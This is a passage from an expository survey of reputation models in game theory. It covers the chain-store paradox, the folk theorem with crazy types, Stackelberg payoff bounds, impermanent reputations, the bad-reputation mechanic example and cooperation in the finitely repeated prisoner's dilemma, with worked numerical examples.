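The first rival always knows which situation it is in. The second rival cannot tell situation A from situation B, and the chain cannot tell B from C.

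In situation C, both rivals know that the chain would lose by fighting. The chain would still fight the first rival, because for all it knows the situation is B. In B, the second rival could not rule out A after a fight, and it would stay out because it could expect 0.5 from entering and 0.8 elsewhere. The chain therefore weighs a loss of 0.2 against an even chance of gaining 1, while sharing the first market would bring in both rivals and earn it 0. The first rival can work this out, so it stays out even though it knows that the chain would lose by fighting. Trockel's objection that there is "nothing to be learned" thus holds only if the rivals know what the chain wants, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

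### Does the assumed type decide the answer?

So far, the entrants' doubt about the chain has always included the possibility that it fights every entrant. Wolitzky points out that a small chance of a chain that always accepts entry would change nothing. The result therefore seems to depend on which unusual type the modeller includes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a cleverly chosen doubt might produce any outcome, and that "nothing in the theory of games" would help anyone choose it.

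Four years later, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a result of this kind in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. According to the folk theorem, if players in an infinitely repeated game are patient enough, almost any average payoffs can occur in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that much the same range of payoffs is possible in a long but finite game with a small chance of "crazy" players, if the modeller can choose the form of the craziness.

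The simpler of their two constructions works in the trust game if the same observer plays in every period. Suppose a public lottery assigns the planner to exploit in a quarter of the periods and honour in the rest. An observer that always trusts then averages 0.5 and the planner averages 1.25, while both get 0 in the one-shot equilibrium. Suppose also that each player has a 0.01 probability of being a type that follows this pattern until somebody breaks it. After a break, an observer of this type always refuses and a planner of this type always exploits.

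A strategic player that breaks the pattern gains once and gets 0 afterwards. If it keeps to the pattern, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having a partner who will do the same until the end, and with enough periods left, that chance is worth more than the one-time gain. Both players keep to the pattern until about 400 periods remain, according to Fudenberg and Maskin's method. In a game of 100,000 periods, the planner exploits the observer in roughly a quarter of the periods, and the observer keeps trusting it.

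A different type would have produced a different history. Both players would average close to 1 with types that always trust and always honour, but only about 0.1 with types that do so in one period out of ten. Each result holds however small the chance of meeting such a type, if the game is long enough.

Fudenberg and Maskin's second construction reaches payoffs below those of the one-shot equilibrium, but it relies on stranger beliefs. Near the end of the game, a player who sees the other break the pattern must become certain that the other is crazy. Kreps objected that a sane player seems more likely than a crazy one to break a pattern that crazy players like. Fudenberg and Maskin responded by letting the crazy type make occasional mistakes at that stage, so that the required belief follows from Bayes' rule. This answers the objection but makes the crazy type even more artificial.

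The theorem is a serious objection to using Kreps and Wilson's model to predict what players will do in every period, but defenders of reputation models can answer it in several ways.

Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by the kind of craziness it requires. A manager who fights every entrant is easier to imagine than one who follows a lottery and resents any departure from it. Milgrom and Roberts give ordinary reasons why a firm might seem to follow a rule. It may have committed itself in advance, a committee may make its decisions, or it may misjudge how rivals respond. They also propose favouring types whose presence leads to behaviour that does not rule those types out.

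As Wolitzky notes, the theorem also covers games in which all players move at the same time and stay for the whole game, whereas the chain's rivals each play once. Threats about the future can make a long-run observer put up with bad treatment today. An observer who played only once would have no future in the game to protect, and would refuse if they knew the lottery had selected exploitation.

The most promising answer is to allow many commitment types instead of choosing one. Fudenberg and Maskin get their range of outcomes by admitting only the type that suits each outcome. Milgrom and Roberts found that they could add chain stores that fight until exactly k towns remain, for every k, without changing the character of the equilibrium, as long as the rule of always fighting kept some probability. Samuelson notes that when many commitment types are possible, the planner "gets to choose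 his favorite type" to imitate. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, used this idea to derive a lower limit on what a patient planner earns in any Nash equilibrium. Finding that limit does not require working out what everyone does in each period.

That answer still holds only if observers give the favourite type some probability, however small. If every rival were certain that no firm would fight on principle, and that all the other rivals were certain of this too, the chain would have no committed type to imitate.

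## How much a reputation is worth to a patient player

The best fixed rule for a planner to imitate is usually to always play the Stackelberg action, which is the action it would most like to commit to publicly. The Stackelberg payoff is what the planner earns when observers respond to that action in their own interest. In the trust game, the action is honouring and the payoff is 1. A chain store would most like to commit to fighting, because rivals would then stay out.

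Levine and Fudenberg proved in 1989 that a patient planner is guaranteed nearly its Stackelberg payoff. The result assumes that each observer plays only once and that observers give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always takes the Stackelberg action. In every Nash equilibrium, the strategic planner's average payoff then has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the planner's discount factor, δ, approaches 1. The average is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so a payoff of 1 in every period averages 1.

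When the planner is patient, doubt about its type rules out the equilibrium of the endless trust game in which observers refuse forever. Manea (2016) writes in *Reputation* that such doubt overturns the folk theorem for games of this kind. More patience usually widens the range of possible outcomes in a repeated game, but here it narrows the range.

### Counting the refusals

The proof starts with a strategic planner that honours trust in every period. Observers refuse only if they think the overall probability that it will honour trust is one half or less. Each time they refuse and the planner honours anyway, its reputation therefore at least doubles, as the chain's did after a price war when b was 1/2. Honoured acts never lower it. From a prior of 0.01, six doublings bring the reputation to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1. So observers can refuse at most six times, however long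 the game lasts.

In general, the number of bad responses is at most K = log μ / log q. Here μ is the prior probability of the committed type, and q is a probability of the Stackelberg action high enough to make observers respond well. Wolitzky states the resulting limit on the average payoff as

(1 − δ^(K+1)) × u + δ^(K+1) × u*

where u* is the Stackelberg payoff and u is the worst the planner can get while taking the Stackelberg action. In the trust game, u is 0 and u* is 1, so with K = 6 the planner is guaranteed δ⁷.

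| Prior | Most refusals | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 6 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

These figures assume the worst case, in which all the refusals come at the start. Manea uses K as the exponent instead of K + 1, which raises the guarantees in the first row slightly, to 0.53 and 0.94 at the two lower discount factors. Patience matters much more than the prior. For a planner with a discount factor of 0.99, making the committed type 10,000 times less likely reduces the guarantee by about 0.11, while lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces it by 0.45.

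The strategic planner may not honour every time, but it could, so its equilibrium strategy must give it at least as high a payoff as always honouring would. The guarantee applies to the average payoff counted from the first period, so it can hold even if the planner eventually loses its reputation.

The formula depends on the prior probability of the imitated type but not on that of any other type, so the theorem avoids much of Fudenberg and Maskin's objection. If observers think the planner is very likely a type that honours 50 times and then exploits for ever, they may well refuse in period 51, but one more honoured act rules that type out.

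### Conduct is enough

Wolitzky stresses that observers need only expect the planner to take the Stackelberg action, not believe that it is committed. Suppose they are sure from the start that a strategic planner will honour, because it would lose all future trust by exploiting. They then learn nothing about its type when it honours, so its reputation stays at 0.01. They still trust it in every period, and it earns the full payoff of 1.

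The proof works only if observers see how the planner behaves even when they refuse. Mailath and Samuelson describe a purchase game with the same payoffs as the trust game, except that the firm chooses its effort only after a customer has bought. If nobody buys, nobody sees any effort, and the firm's reputation cannot grow. The firm can therefore earn 0 in equilibrium even when customers think it may be committed to high effort. The chain store does not have this problem because it wants rivals to stay out, even though they learn nothing about it while they do.

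### Noisy records

Observers often see only reviews or test results, which can be wrong. Even a planner that always honours will sometimes get a bad review, so a single one lowers its reputation without destroying it. Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends their theorem to this case. A patient enough planner is still guaranteed nearly its Stackelberg payoff if different strategies lead to different patterns of evidence.

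Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, derived explicit limits using relative entropy, a measure of how wrong a forecast is. If outcome y really has probability P(y) and observers give it Q(y), their error is

Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

which is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. Observers with a prior of μ for the committed type always give a record at least μ times the probability that this type would produce it. It follows that if the planner behaves like the committed type, the observers' expected errors over the whole game add up to at most −log μ. For a prior of 0.01, that is 4.6, using natural logarithms.

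When observers see every action, they refuse only if their error is at least log 2, or 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6, so there can again be at most six refusals. Now suppose that reviews are good two times in three when the planner honours and one time in three when it exploits. An observer who thinks honouring and exploiting are equally likely expects a good review half the time. If the planner honours, this observer's error is only 0.057, so the total of 4.6 allows about 81 refusals on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, the planner's guarantee falls from 0.93 to 0.19. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 brings it back to 0.92.

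Mailath and Samuelson point out that noise can nevertheless increase the advantage of having a reputation over having none. In their product-choice game, a firm's average payoff is 2 if it always works hard and customers buy its customised product, and 1 if it never works hard and they buy the standard one. If reviews are as unreliable as in the example and everyone knows that the firm is strategic, it never works hard in any equilibrium. But a small chance that the firm is committed to hard work guarantees it an average payoff of nearly 2 if it is patient.

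### Honouring just over half the time

A planner can do better than always honouring. If observers were sure that it would honour with probability 0.51 in each period, they would still trust it, and it would average 1.49 because exploiting them yields 2. The planner can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to 1.5 but cannot be sure of reaching it, because at a probability of exactly one half observers are indifferent between trusting and refusing, so they may refuse.

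The planner can use this only if observers give some probability to a type that mixes in this way. It also needs much more patience, because a planner that honours trust 51% of the time has almost the same record as one that does not deserve trust. The table applies the entropy bound to the trust game, assuming that observers see every action and give the imitated type a prior probability of 0.01.

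| Probability of honouring | Payoff once trusted | Expected refusals, at most | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 | At δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 81 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 0.60 | 1.40 | 229 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| 0.51 | 1.49 | 23,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which of these four types is best to imitate depends on how patient the planner is. At a discount factor of 0.99, the planner gets the best guarantee by always honouring. At 0.999, it does better by exploiting a third of the time. Imitating the type that honours 51% of the time provides no guarantee even at 0.9999.

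### When one record fits two kinds of conduct

Some reputations depend on acting in the right circumstances. A country that wants to deter attacks needs its neighbours to believe that it will fight if attacked and leave them alone otherwise. If they know only how often it has fought, they may not be able to tell whether it fights only when attacked or at random. The earlier bounds then guarantee very little, because attacking is a sensible response to a country that fights at random.

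Luo and Wolitzky (2024) found in *Marginal Reputation* that observers can sometimes work out the answer from the planner's interests. In their deterrence game, the planner privately sees a signal, correct with probability p, of whether it has been attacked. When the signal shows no attack, the planner gets 1 for staying peaceful and x for fighting; when it shows an attack, the planner gets y for staying peaceful and 0 for fighting.

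If the planner sees an attack in only one of two periods and fights in only one of them, fighting the attacker gives it a total payoff of 0 + 1 = 1, and fighting the peaceful neighbour gives it x + y. When x + y is less than 1, a strategic planner that fights this often will aim its fights at attackers. Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy "confound-defeating" if it gives the planner a strictly higher payoff than any other strategy that would leave the same visible record, whenever observers respond in a way that fits that record.

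With p = 0.95 and x = y = 0.3, a patient planner is guaranteed nearly 0.95, its full Stackelberg payoff. With x = y = 0.7, the planner would rather fight when it has not been attacked. Its neighbours know this, so fighting does not deter them, and it earns only about 0.72 if they think commitment is unlikely.

The first result also depends on which committed types observers consider possible. If they think the planner may be committed to fighting at random, the result holds only if they think a commitment to fighting attackers is sufficiently more likely.

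### Observers who look ahead

A long-run observer that is sure the planner will take the Stackelberg action may still not play its best response to that action, because it fears how the planner will react later.

Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which both players can get 10 in every period. The observer has another response that gives it 9 and the planner −7. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the planner is an "enforcement" type, which cooperates only as long as the observer alternates between the two responses. If the observer stops alternating, this type switches to an action that leaves the observer with at most 1 from then on. A patient observer averages about 9.5 by alternating. If it always chooses the response that should give both players 10, it can expect at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. It therefore keeps alternating, and the planner averages 1.5 instead of 10. The planner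 can't show that it isn't an enforcement type by cooperating, because an enforcement type would cooperate too.

The observer has no reason to fear punishment if the planner's Stackelberg action already holds the observer to the lowest payoff the planner could impose. A chain that always fights leaves its rival with 0 at best, and no punishment can push the rival lower. If the chain is patient enough relative to a long-run rival, it still gets nearly its Stackelberg payoff. A planner that always honours gives the observer 1, which punishment could reduce.

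Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas, in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, derived a more general lower limit, which is the planner's worst payoff across all responses that give the observer at least what it could secure for itself. In the trust game, the observer can secure 0 by refusing, so the limit for a planner that always honours trust is also 0. Long-run observers can therefore reduce the value of a reputation for honouring trust more than that of a reputation for fighting.

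Noise can help here if it makes the planner see the observer's actions imperfectly. Misunderstandings will then occasionally trigger the planner's planned punishments, and the observer will learn what they are. Mailath and Samuelson report that the planner may then get even more than the Stackelberg payoff, because a long-run observer can learn to respond to a complicated rule. This result assumes that the observer gives some probability to a type that follows the rule, which is harder to justify for more elaborate rules.

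If both players are equally patient, reputation can fail even when they want the same thing. Suppose each gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, showed that a player who might be committed to B may earn close to the minimum of 0 if both are very patient and commitment is very unlikely, even though that player can keep choosing B to persuade the other to follow. Wolitzky explains that as both become more patient, the number of times the first player is willing to choose B grows in proportion to how convinced the second must be before it has to respond, so the added patience does not help the first player win the other over.

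### Observers who care about the type

Observers may also care about a planner's type for its own sake. A diner, for example, wants a cook who is talented as well as hardworking. *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei, 2018) studies planners who know something that directly affects observers' payoffs, such as the level of market demand.

In Pei's main example, a rival that enters and is fought loses 1 if the market state is "high" and gains 1 if it is "low". Only the incumbent knows the state. If rivals think incumbents fight more often in the low state, each fight makes them more confident that the next entrant will be fought, but also more willing to enter. Pei found that this can make the usual guarantee fail when committed types are rare.

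The guarantee holds again if fighting costs the incumbent an extra η in the low state. If the probability of the high state is above one half, a patient incumbent can count on nearly 2 in that state, its payoff from fighting when rivals stay out. In the low state, it can count on the larger of 2 − η and 1.

If rivals initially think the low state more likely and commitment is rare, the theory also predicts that the incumbent always fights in the high state. In the low state, it picks at random between always fighting and never fighting, and then sticks to its choice. Once it has given way, rivals become even more convinced that the state is low, and the incumbent cannot regain a high payoff. In the original theorem, by contrast, a patient planner can often recover from a lapse, so it may have good reason to lapse occasionally.

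### Observers with a wrong model

All these results assume that observers know what a committed planner's record would look like. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, studies what happens when they are slightly wrong. In the product-choice game with noisy reviews, a firm that always works hard gets good reviews two thirds of the time. Suppose customers think a committed firm would get them one percentage point more often. No firm can produce such a record, so a long record always fits a strategic firm better, and the firm's reputation shrinks towards zero. Vong concludes that a patient firm then earns no more than it would if everyone knew it was strategic. With these reviews, it earns 1 instead of nearly 2, however small the customers' mistake.

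Customers' mistaken expectations do less harm if the firm can meet them. Suppose the committed type works hard 60% of the time, which produces 53% good reviews, but customers expect 55%. The firm can reach 55% by working hard 65% of the time, and Vong shows that it can build a reputation for working that hard.

The claim that reputation collapses is hard to reconcile with Gossner's method. If the firm always works hard, a mistake of one percentage point adds only about 0.0002 per period to the limit on customers' total error. Customers switch to the standard product only if their error reaches about 0.057, so in the long run they could buy it in at most 0.4% of periods, and the firm would earn about 1.99. Mailath and Samuelson apply the same reasoning to customers who keep receiving outside evidence that a firm is strategic, and find that reputation still has an effect.

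The firm's reputation may well shrink as Vong describes, but customers only need to expect hard work, whatever type they think the firm is. Vong's proof seems weakest in inferring the firm's payoff from customers' mistakes. Customers' mistakes about a strategic firm become negligible in the discounted average, and Vong infers that the firm can earn no more than it would if its type were known. But the prospect of customers' mistakes in the distant future can reward the firm for working hard now, while hardly affecting that average.

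If the entropy calculation is right, the guaranteed payoff falls gradually as customers' expectations become less realistic. It would still be about 1.39 if customers expected a committed firm to get 75% good reviews, and would fall to 1, the payoff without any reputation, if they expected about 77%.

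## How reputations are spent, lost and turned harmful

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a patient planner often must lose its reputation eventually, even when it is guaranteed a high average payoff. In their model, the planner's type never changes, and observers see its actions only through noisy signals such as reviews. Any review can follow any action, but a long enough series of reviews would show how the planner is acting. If a strategic planner would not choose the committed type's conduct in a single round, then in every Nash equilibrium, observers who face a strategic planner eventually become practically certain that it is strategic.

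### Why lapses pay and add up

A planner loses less reputation by exploiting observers when they are already nearly sure that it is committed, because they attribute a bad review to noise. In a trust game where reviews are right two times in three and observers expect a strategic planner to exploit them, a good review raises a reputation for being committed from 0.5 to 0.67, and a bad one lowers it to 0.33. Exploiting raises the chance of a bad review from one third to two thirds, so the planner's reputation ends up 0.11 lower on average than if it had not exploited them. At a reputation of 0.99, a good review raises it to 0.995 and a bad one lowers it only to 0.980, so the average loss is about 0.005. The immediate gain from exploiting is 1 in both cases.

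A strategic planner that exploits in one period out of ten gets good reviews 63.3% of the time instead of 66.7%. Nobody could notice this difference in a short record, but observers who know that strategic planners behave this way will typically lower the planner's reputation from 0.99 to 0.01 within about 3,700 periods.

Even a planner that foresees this cannot always honour in equilibrium if observers respond only to reputation. If observers expected a strategic planner always to honour, they could learn nothing about its type from reviews, and a bad review would not hurt its reputation. Cripps and colleagues point out that the planner would then have no reason to honour. It must therefore exploit with some probability in every period, so observers keep learning about its type.

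Their proof also covers equilibria in which observers respond to other features of the record. If a strategic planner kept some reputation forever, observers would eventually expect the same conduct from both types and would keep trusting the planner for a long time, whatever the next review was. The planner sees the same reviews, so it would know this and exploit their trust, contrary to what they expected.

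This argument depends on noise. When observers see every action and the committed type never exploits, one lapse exposes the planner, and the risk of exposure can keep it honest indefinitely. If the committed type honours trust only three quarters of the time, a single lapse could come from either type, and the theorem applies again.

### A high average and a poor ending

In the product-choice game with these reviews, a small chance of commitment raises a patient firm's average payoff from 1 to nearly 2. Cripps and colleagues show that play eventually approaches an equilibrium of the game in which the firm's type is known, so the firm's per-period payoff falls back to 1. If the fall comes late enough, it barely lowers the average. At a discount factor of 0.999, the first 5,000 periods carry more than 99% of the weight.

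The two theorems also differ in what they hold fixed. Levine and Fudenberg fix the initial reputation and ask how patient the planner must be, while Cripps and colleagues fix the planner's patience and wait until the reputation is too small for that patience to be enough.

Customers who arrive late do worse. In this version of the game, a customer gets 3 from the customised product of a hard-working firm and 1 from the standard product of a firm that does not try. A regulator who cares about all customers equally should therefore not be much reassured by the firm's high average.

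### Renewed doubt and short memories

A reputation can last if observers never become sure of the planner's type. For example, a restaurant may change hands without its diners noticing. Wolitzky reports a 2012 result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a planner whose type is redrawn from the original distribution with a small fixed probability each period. Whatever the record, a committed planner may then have just taken over. If a redraw has probability one in a thousand and one planner in a hundred is committed, observers must give this a probability of at least one in 100,000. From any point in equilibrium, the planner is therefore guaranteed roughly as much as a newcomer with a reputation of one in 100,000. In the trust game with visible actions and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 0.84, compared with 0.93 for a newcomer with a reputation of one in a hundred.

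Replacement can also give a competent firm a reason to keep working hard to distinguish itself from an inept one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which the inept firm never works hard. If types never change, the competent firm never works hard either, at least in equilibria where its effort is a fixed function of its reputation. After enough good results, customers would be so sure of it that it could safely stop, and this removes its incentive to work hard earlier too. With occasional replacement, customers always have some doubt, so a bad result always hurts the firm's reputation. If effort costs little enough, the competent firm can then keep working hard forever. Replacement must not be too frequent, because if firms changed type every period, customers could learn nothing useful from past results.

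Doubt also returns when observers see only recent behaviour. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), which Wolitzky summarises, observers see the planner's last K actions and choose how much to trust it. The more they trust it, the more it gains from exploiting them. In equilibrium, trust rises gradually with the time since the planner last exploited someone. Once the planner has behaved well for K periods, it exploits as much as it can, and the cycle starts again.

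Trust must keep rising because each increase has to reward the planner for resisting a larger temptation. Suppose the planner earns an amount equal to the observers' trust if it honours that trust, and twice as much if it exploits it. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is indifferent between the two if trust is 1 just after a betrayal, then 1.56, 1.86 and 2.04 after one, two and three clean periods. If observers can see only three periods back, a fourth clean period cannot improve the record, so the planner exploits their trust after the third. Observers know this but still trust a clean record, because a committed planner always has one.

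### How much good conduct a high payoff requires

Even where a reputation can last, a planner that is guaranteed a payoff may not behave well consistently. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, studied how often a patient strategic planner takes its Stackelberg action when observers see everything it does and may suspect that it is committed to that action. This frequency, discounted in the same way as payoffs, can be anything from a minimum, F*, to 1, depending on the equilibrium.

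F* is the minimum use of the Stackelberg action that still gives the planner at least its Stackelberg payoff in a one-period problem. The planner's conduct in this problem may include a lottery between two plans, and observers respond in their own interest. Li and Pei's main result is that a patient planner can come arbitrarily close to this minimum in an equilibrium of the repeated game.

In the trust game, F* is one third. Observers trust in two thirds of the periods, and the planner honours in half of those, which is just enough to make trusting worthwhile. The planner earns an average of 1.5 when they trust it and 0 when they refuse, so it averages 1 overall, the same as if it always honoured. But observers average 0 instead of the 1 they would get if it always honoured, so the planner's reputation does them no good.

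The planner would have to behave better if observers had a better alternative to trusting it. If observers earned 0.2 by refusing, they would trust only if the planner honoured at least 60% of the time, and F* would rise to 0.43. Li and Pei reach a similar conclusion about the product-choice game, where subsidising the basic product raises the minimum frequency of high effort.

### When every type is tempted

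In the models described so far, the planner imitates a type that follows a rule without temptation. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) removes that type. In its model, every seller earns 1 by exploiting a buyer's trust and 1 − θ by working hard, where θ is a cost between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. A buyer gains b from hard work, loses c from exploitation, and trusts only if the probability of hard work is at least c / (b + c).

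When b and c are equal, this cutoff is one half. A seller who could commit publicly to working hard half the time would earn 1 − θ/2. Suppose the cost θ is either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew the cost, a patient seller could earn at most 0.8 when it is low and 0.4 when it is high. If buyers don't know the cost, the low-cost seller can still earn at most 0.8, but the high-cost seller can earn up to about 0.62. Pei found that this limit depends on the lowest cost that buyers consider possible, however small a probability they give it.

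The high-cost seller can profit for so long because the low-cost seller also betrays buyers sometimes, so a betrayal damages a reputation for low cost without destroying it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a high-cost seller always exploits buyers when its reputation is close to 1 and otherwise works hard some of the time to rebuild it. Buyers learn slowly, and eventually they stop learning and the seller stops profiting from their uncertainty about its cost.

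This makes imitation more believable, because nobody has to be immune to temptation. But it also weakens the prediction, because there are other equilibria in which no buyer ever trusts and every seller earns 0.

### The honest mechanic who loses every customer

These planners would all like to exploit somebody. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that reputation can also ruin a planner that wants exactly what its observers want.

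A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. In a numerical version of the example, the right repair gives the customer and an honest mechanic 1 each, and the wrong repair gives each of them -2. If the customer stays away, both get 0. The mechanic has a 0.01 chance of being bad, meaning he replaces every engine. Each customer comes only once and knows which repairs the mechanic did before, but not which repairs those cars needed.

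If everyone knew the mechanic was honest, customers could hire him every time and both sides would earn 1. A bad mechanic gives the customer an average of −0.5, so customers who expected an honest mechanic to do honest work would hire him unless the chance that he was bad exceeded two thirds. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a bad one replaces them all, so a single tune-up proves that he is honest and each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. The probability that he is bad is 0.56 after seven replacements in a row and 0.72 after eight.

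Suppose the mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he earns 1 today and nobody ever hires him again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 2 but proves his honesty, and can earn 1 from every later customer. At a discount factor of 0.9, the tune-up is worth −2 + 9 = 7, compared with 1 for replacing the engine, so he does the tune-up. Wolitzky gives a general cutoff for the discount factor above which the mechanic prefers the tune-up, and with these payoffs it is 0.75.

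The eighth customer can work out that an honest mechanic would now do a tune-up whatever the car needed. That is worth −0.5 to the customer, the same as a bad mechanic's work, so the customer stays away. The mechanic then loses his business after seven replacements instead of eight, which gives the seventh customer the same worry. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires a mechanic who is honest with probability 0.99. If he had done honest work, the chance of his first eight cars all needing engines would have been one in 256.

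This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, they may hire him occasionally, but his average payoff still approaches 0 as he becomes more patient. Patience usually strengthens reputations, but here it makes him more willing to harm a customer to protect his own.

### What the unravelling needs

As in Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, customers who stay away learn nothing, because the mechanic cannot repair cars that nobody brings him. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) treat this lack of learning as the crucial feature of staying away. They also require that anything the mechanic could do to attract customers might look like a bad mechanic's work, and that he can avoid looking bad by doing something that serves customers worse.

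An unmistakable signal of honesty can therefore solve the problem. If the mechanic can pay customers enough to make even a random repair worth having, then in one equilibrium an honest mechanic does so once and keeps his customers from then on. Reports on whether past repairs worked are less helpful. Ely and colleagues find that the unravelling persists if those reports are at all inaccurate.

Mechanics who would do the right repair regardless of the effect on their reputation can help too, but only if there are enough of them. With the payoffs above, if more than a third of mechanics are like this, customers will come whatever the others do. When both these mechanics and bad ones are rare, these must be vastly more common than bad ones to rule out the collapse, because an ordinary honest mechanic with a suspicious record still wants to prove that he isn't bad.

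The loss also depends on customers having short horizons, since Ely and Välimäki show that it can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A customer who will return can benefit later from what today's repair reveals, but a one-time customer bears the whole risk while only others benefit from the information.

Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, asked whether it would help if customers knew less about the past. If they see a long but limited stretch of history, the collapse still happens. Some customers stay away because of a run of engine replacements, and later ones because they see that nobody came, so the original suspicion persists. In the numerical example, customers who see only the last seven repairs never have enough evidence to refuse. The mechanic can then work honestly, but customers also hire every bad mechanic.

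Word of mouth can do better. In Sperisen's model, a customer hears about the previous visit with probability λ, the one before it with probability λ², and so on. If λ is below about one third, an average of less than half a future customer hears about each visit, and the honest mechanic always does the right repair. A few well-informed customers still avoid a bad mechanic.

Evidence from real garages partly fits this story. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that car owners in California were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car in an emissions inspection than to one that had failed it, so a garage can lose business by reporting a real fault. In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) sent undercover researchers to garages with a test car, posing as either one-time or repeat customers. Unnecessary and missed repairs were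 both widespread, and garages did not do significantly better when they could expect repeat business. Mechanics who fear looking dishonest would be expected to miss repairs, but so would careless ones, and these garages still had customers.

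## When reputation building brings cooperation and when it brings conflict

The mechanic's concern for his reputation hurts both him and his customers. More often, a planner gains from building a reputation, while observers may gain or lose. One can tell which by comparing the observers' payoffs with what they would have earned if nobody could build a reputation.

In the trust game with a known last period, everyone gets 0 if nobody can build a reputation. If a strategic planner imitates an agent that always honours trust, each observer who trusts it gains 1 while the imitation lasts. If it honours trust 95 times and then exploits the next observer, 95 observers gain 1 each and one loses 1.

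Rivals in the chain-store game would prefer that the chain had no reputation, because a chain known to be weak lets them all in. In Selten's game with a one-in-ten chance that the chain is strong, each of the first 17 rivals earns 1 instead of 2.

An observer in the trust game can always get 0 by refusing, which is what it would get without any reputation, so reputation cannot make it worse off on average if its beliefs are accurate. Reputation can make a rival worse off, because the rival can guarantee itself only 1 by staying out but would have earned 2 by entering against a chain without a reputation. The mechanic's customers can also lose, because they would gain from hiring a mechanic they knew to be honest. Observers who cannot lose may still gain nothing, as in Li and Pei's equilibrium where a patient planner exploits half of those who trust it.

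### Cooperating with someone who might return the favour

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −1. If it is certain that both players are strategic and they know how many rounds they will play, backward induction implies that they defect in every round.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) added a small chance that one player, the planner, is committed to tit-for-tat. This rule cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

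Suppose the partner thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the planner is a tit-for-tat player, and 100 rounds remain. If a strategic planner defects while the partner cooperates, it gets 1.5 immediately. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the partner now knows the planner is strategic. Both defect from then on, and the planner gets nothing more.

The planner's loss from defecting depends on what the partner would otherwise do. The partner could cooperate until the planner defects, then defect for the rest of the game. It would earn 1 per round against tit-for-tat, or 100 in total, and lose at most 1 against a strategic planner. With a 0.1 probability of facing tit-for-tat, the partner's expected payoff in equilibrium must therefore be at least 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9.

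The partner does at least as well if a strategic planner also plays tit-for-tat. Because the planner then repays each defection, it never falls more than 2.5 behind its partner, so it earns most of what the partner earns. The proof shows that even if the partner defects in the current round, the planner earns at least 4.3 in total by cooperating and at most 1.5 by defecting.

This guarantee grows with the number of rounds left, while the gain from defecting does not. With these payoffs, a strategic planner plays tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain, or more than 702 if the chance of the committed type is only 0.01. During this time the partner has little reason to defect either. If it defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gets 1.5 and then −1, for a total of 0.5, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating in both rounds.

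In every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. The formula of Kreps and colleagues puts this limit at 236 in this example, so the players cooperate in at least 97% of a 10,000-round game. Both average close to 1 per round, compared with 0 without the doubt about type. The limits are loose, and the researchers did not work out exactly how play ends because it is very complex.

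The partner also gains from the imitation, so it may knowingly play along. In one variant, the partner knows that the planner is strategic, but the planner is not sure that the partner knows. The planner plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the partner, and the partner acts as if deceived.

The result depends on whether the committed type is willing to return cooperation. Kreps and colleagues also considered a type that prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. If only one player might be of this type, both defect throughout. If both might be, they may cooperate for a long time or not at all, because even a player who likes mutual cooperation will not cooperate unless it expects the other to. Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it appeared to predict behaviour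 well.

### Two players who both want to look tough

A reputation for toughness is most profitable when the other side has no such reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a chain that faces the same rival throughout. This rival may be strong too, meaning it would rather enter and face a price war than stay out.

Suppose a weak chain loses 1 in each period of fighting and a weak rival loses 0.5. If the rival gives in first, the chain earns 1.5 per period for the rest of the game. If the chain gives in first, the rival earns 0.5 per period. Economists call this a war of attrition, because each wants the other to give in and can pretend to be strong by fighting on.

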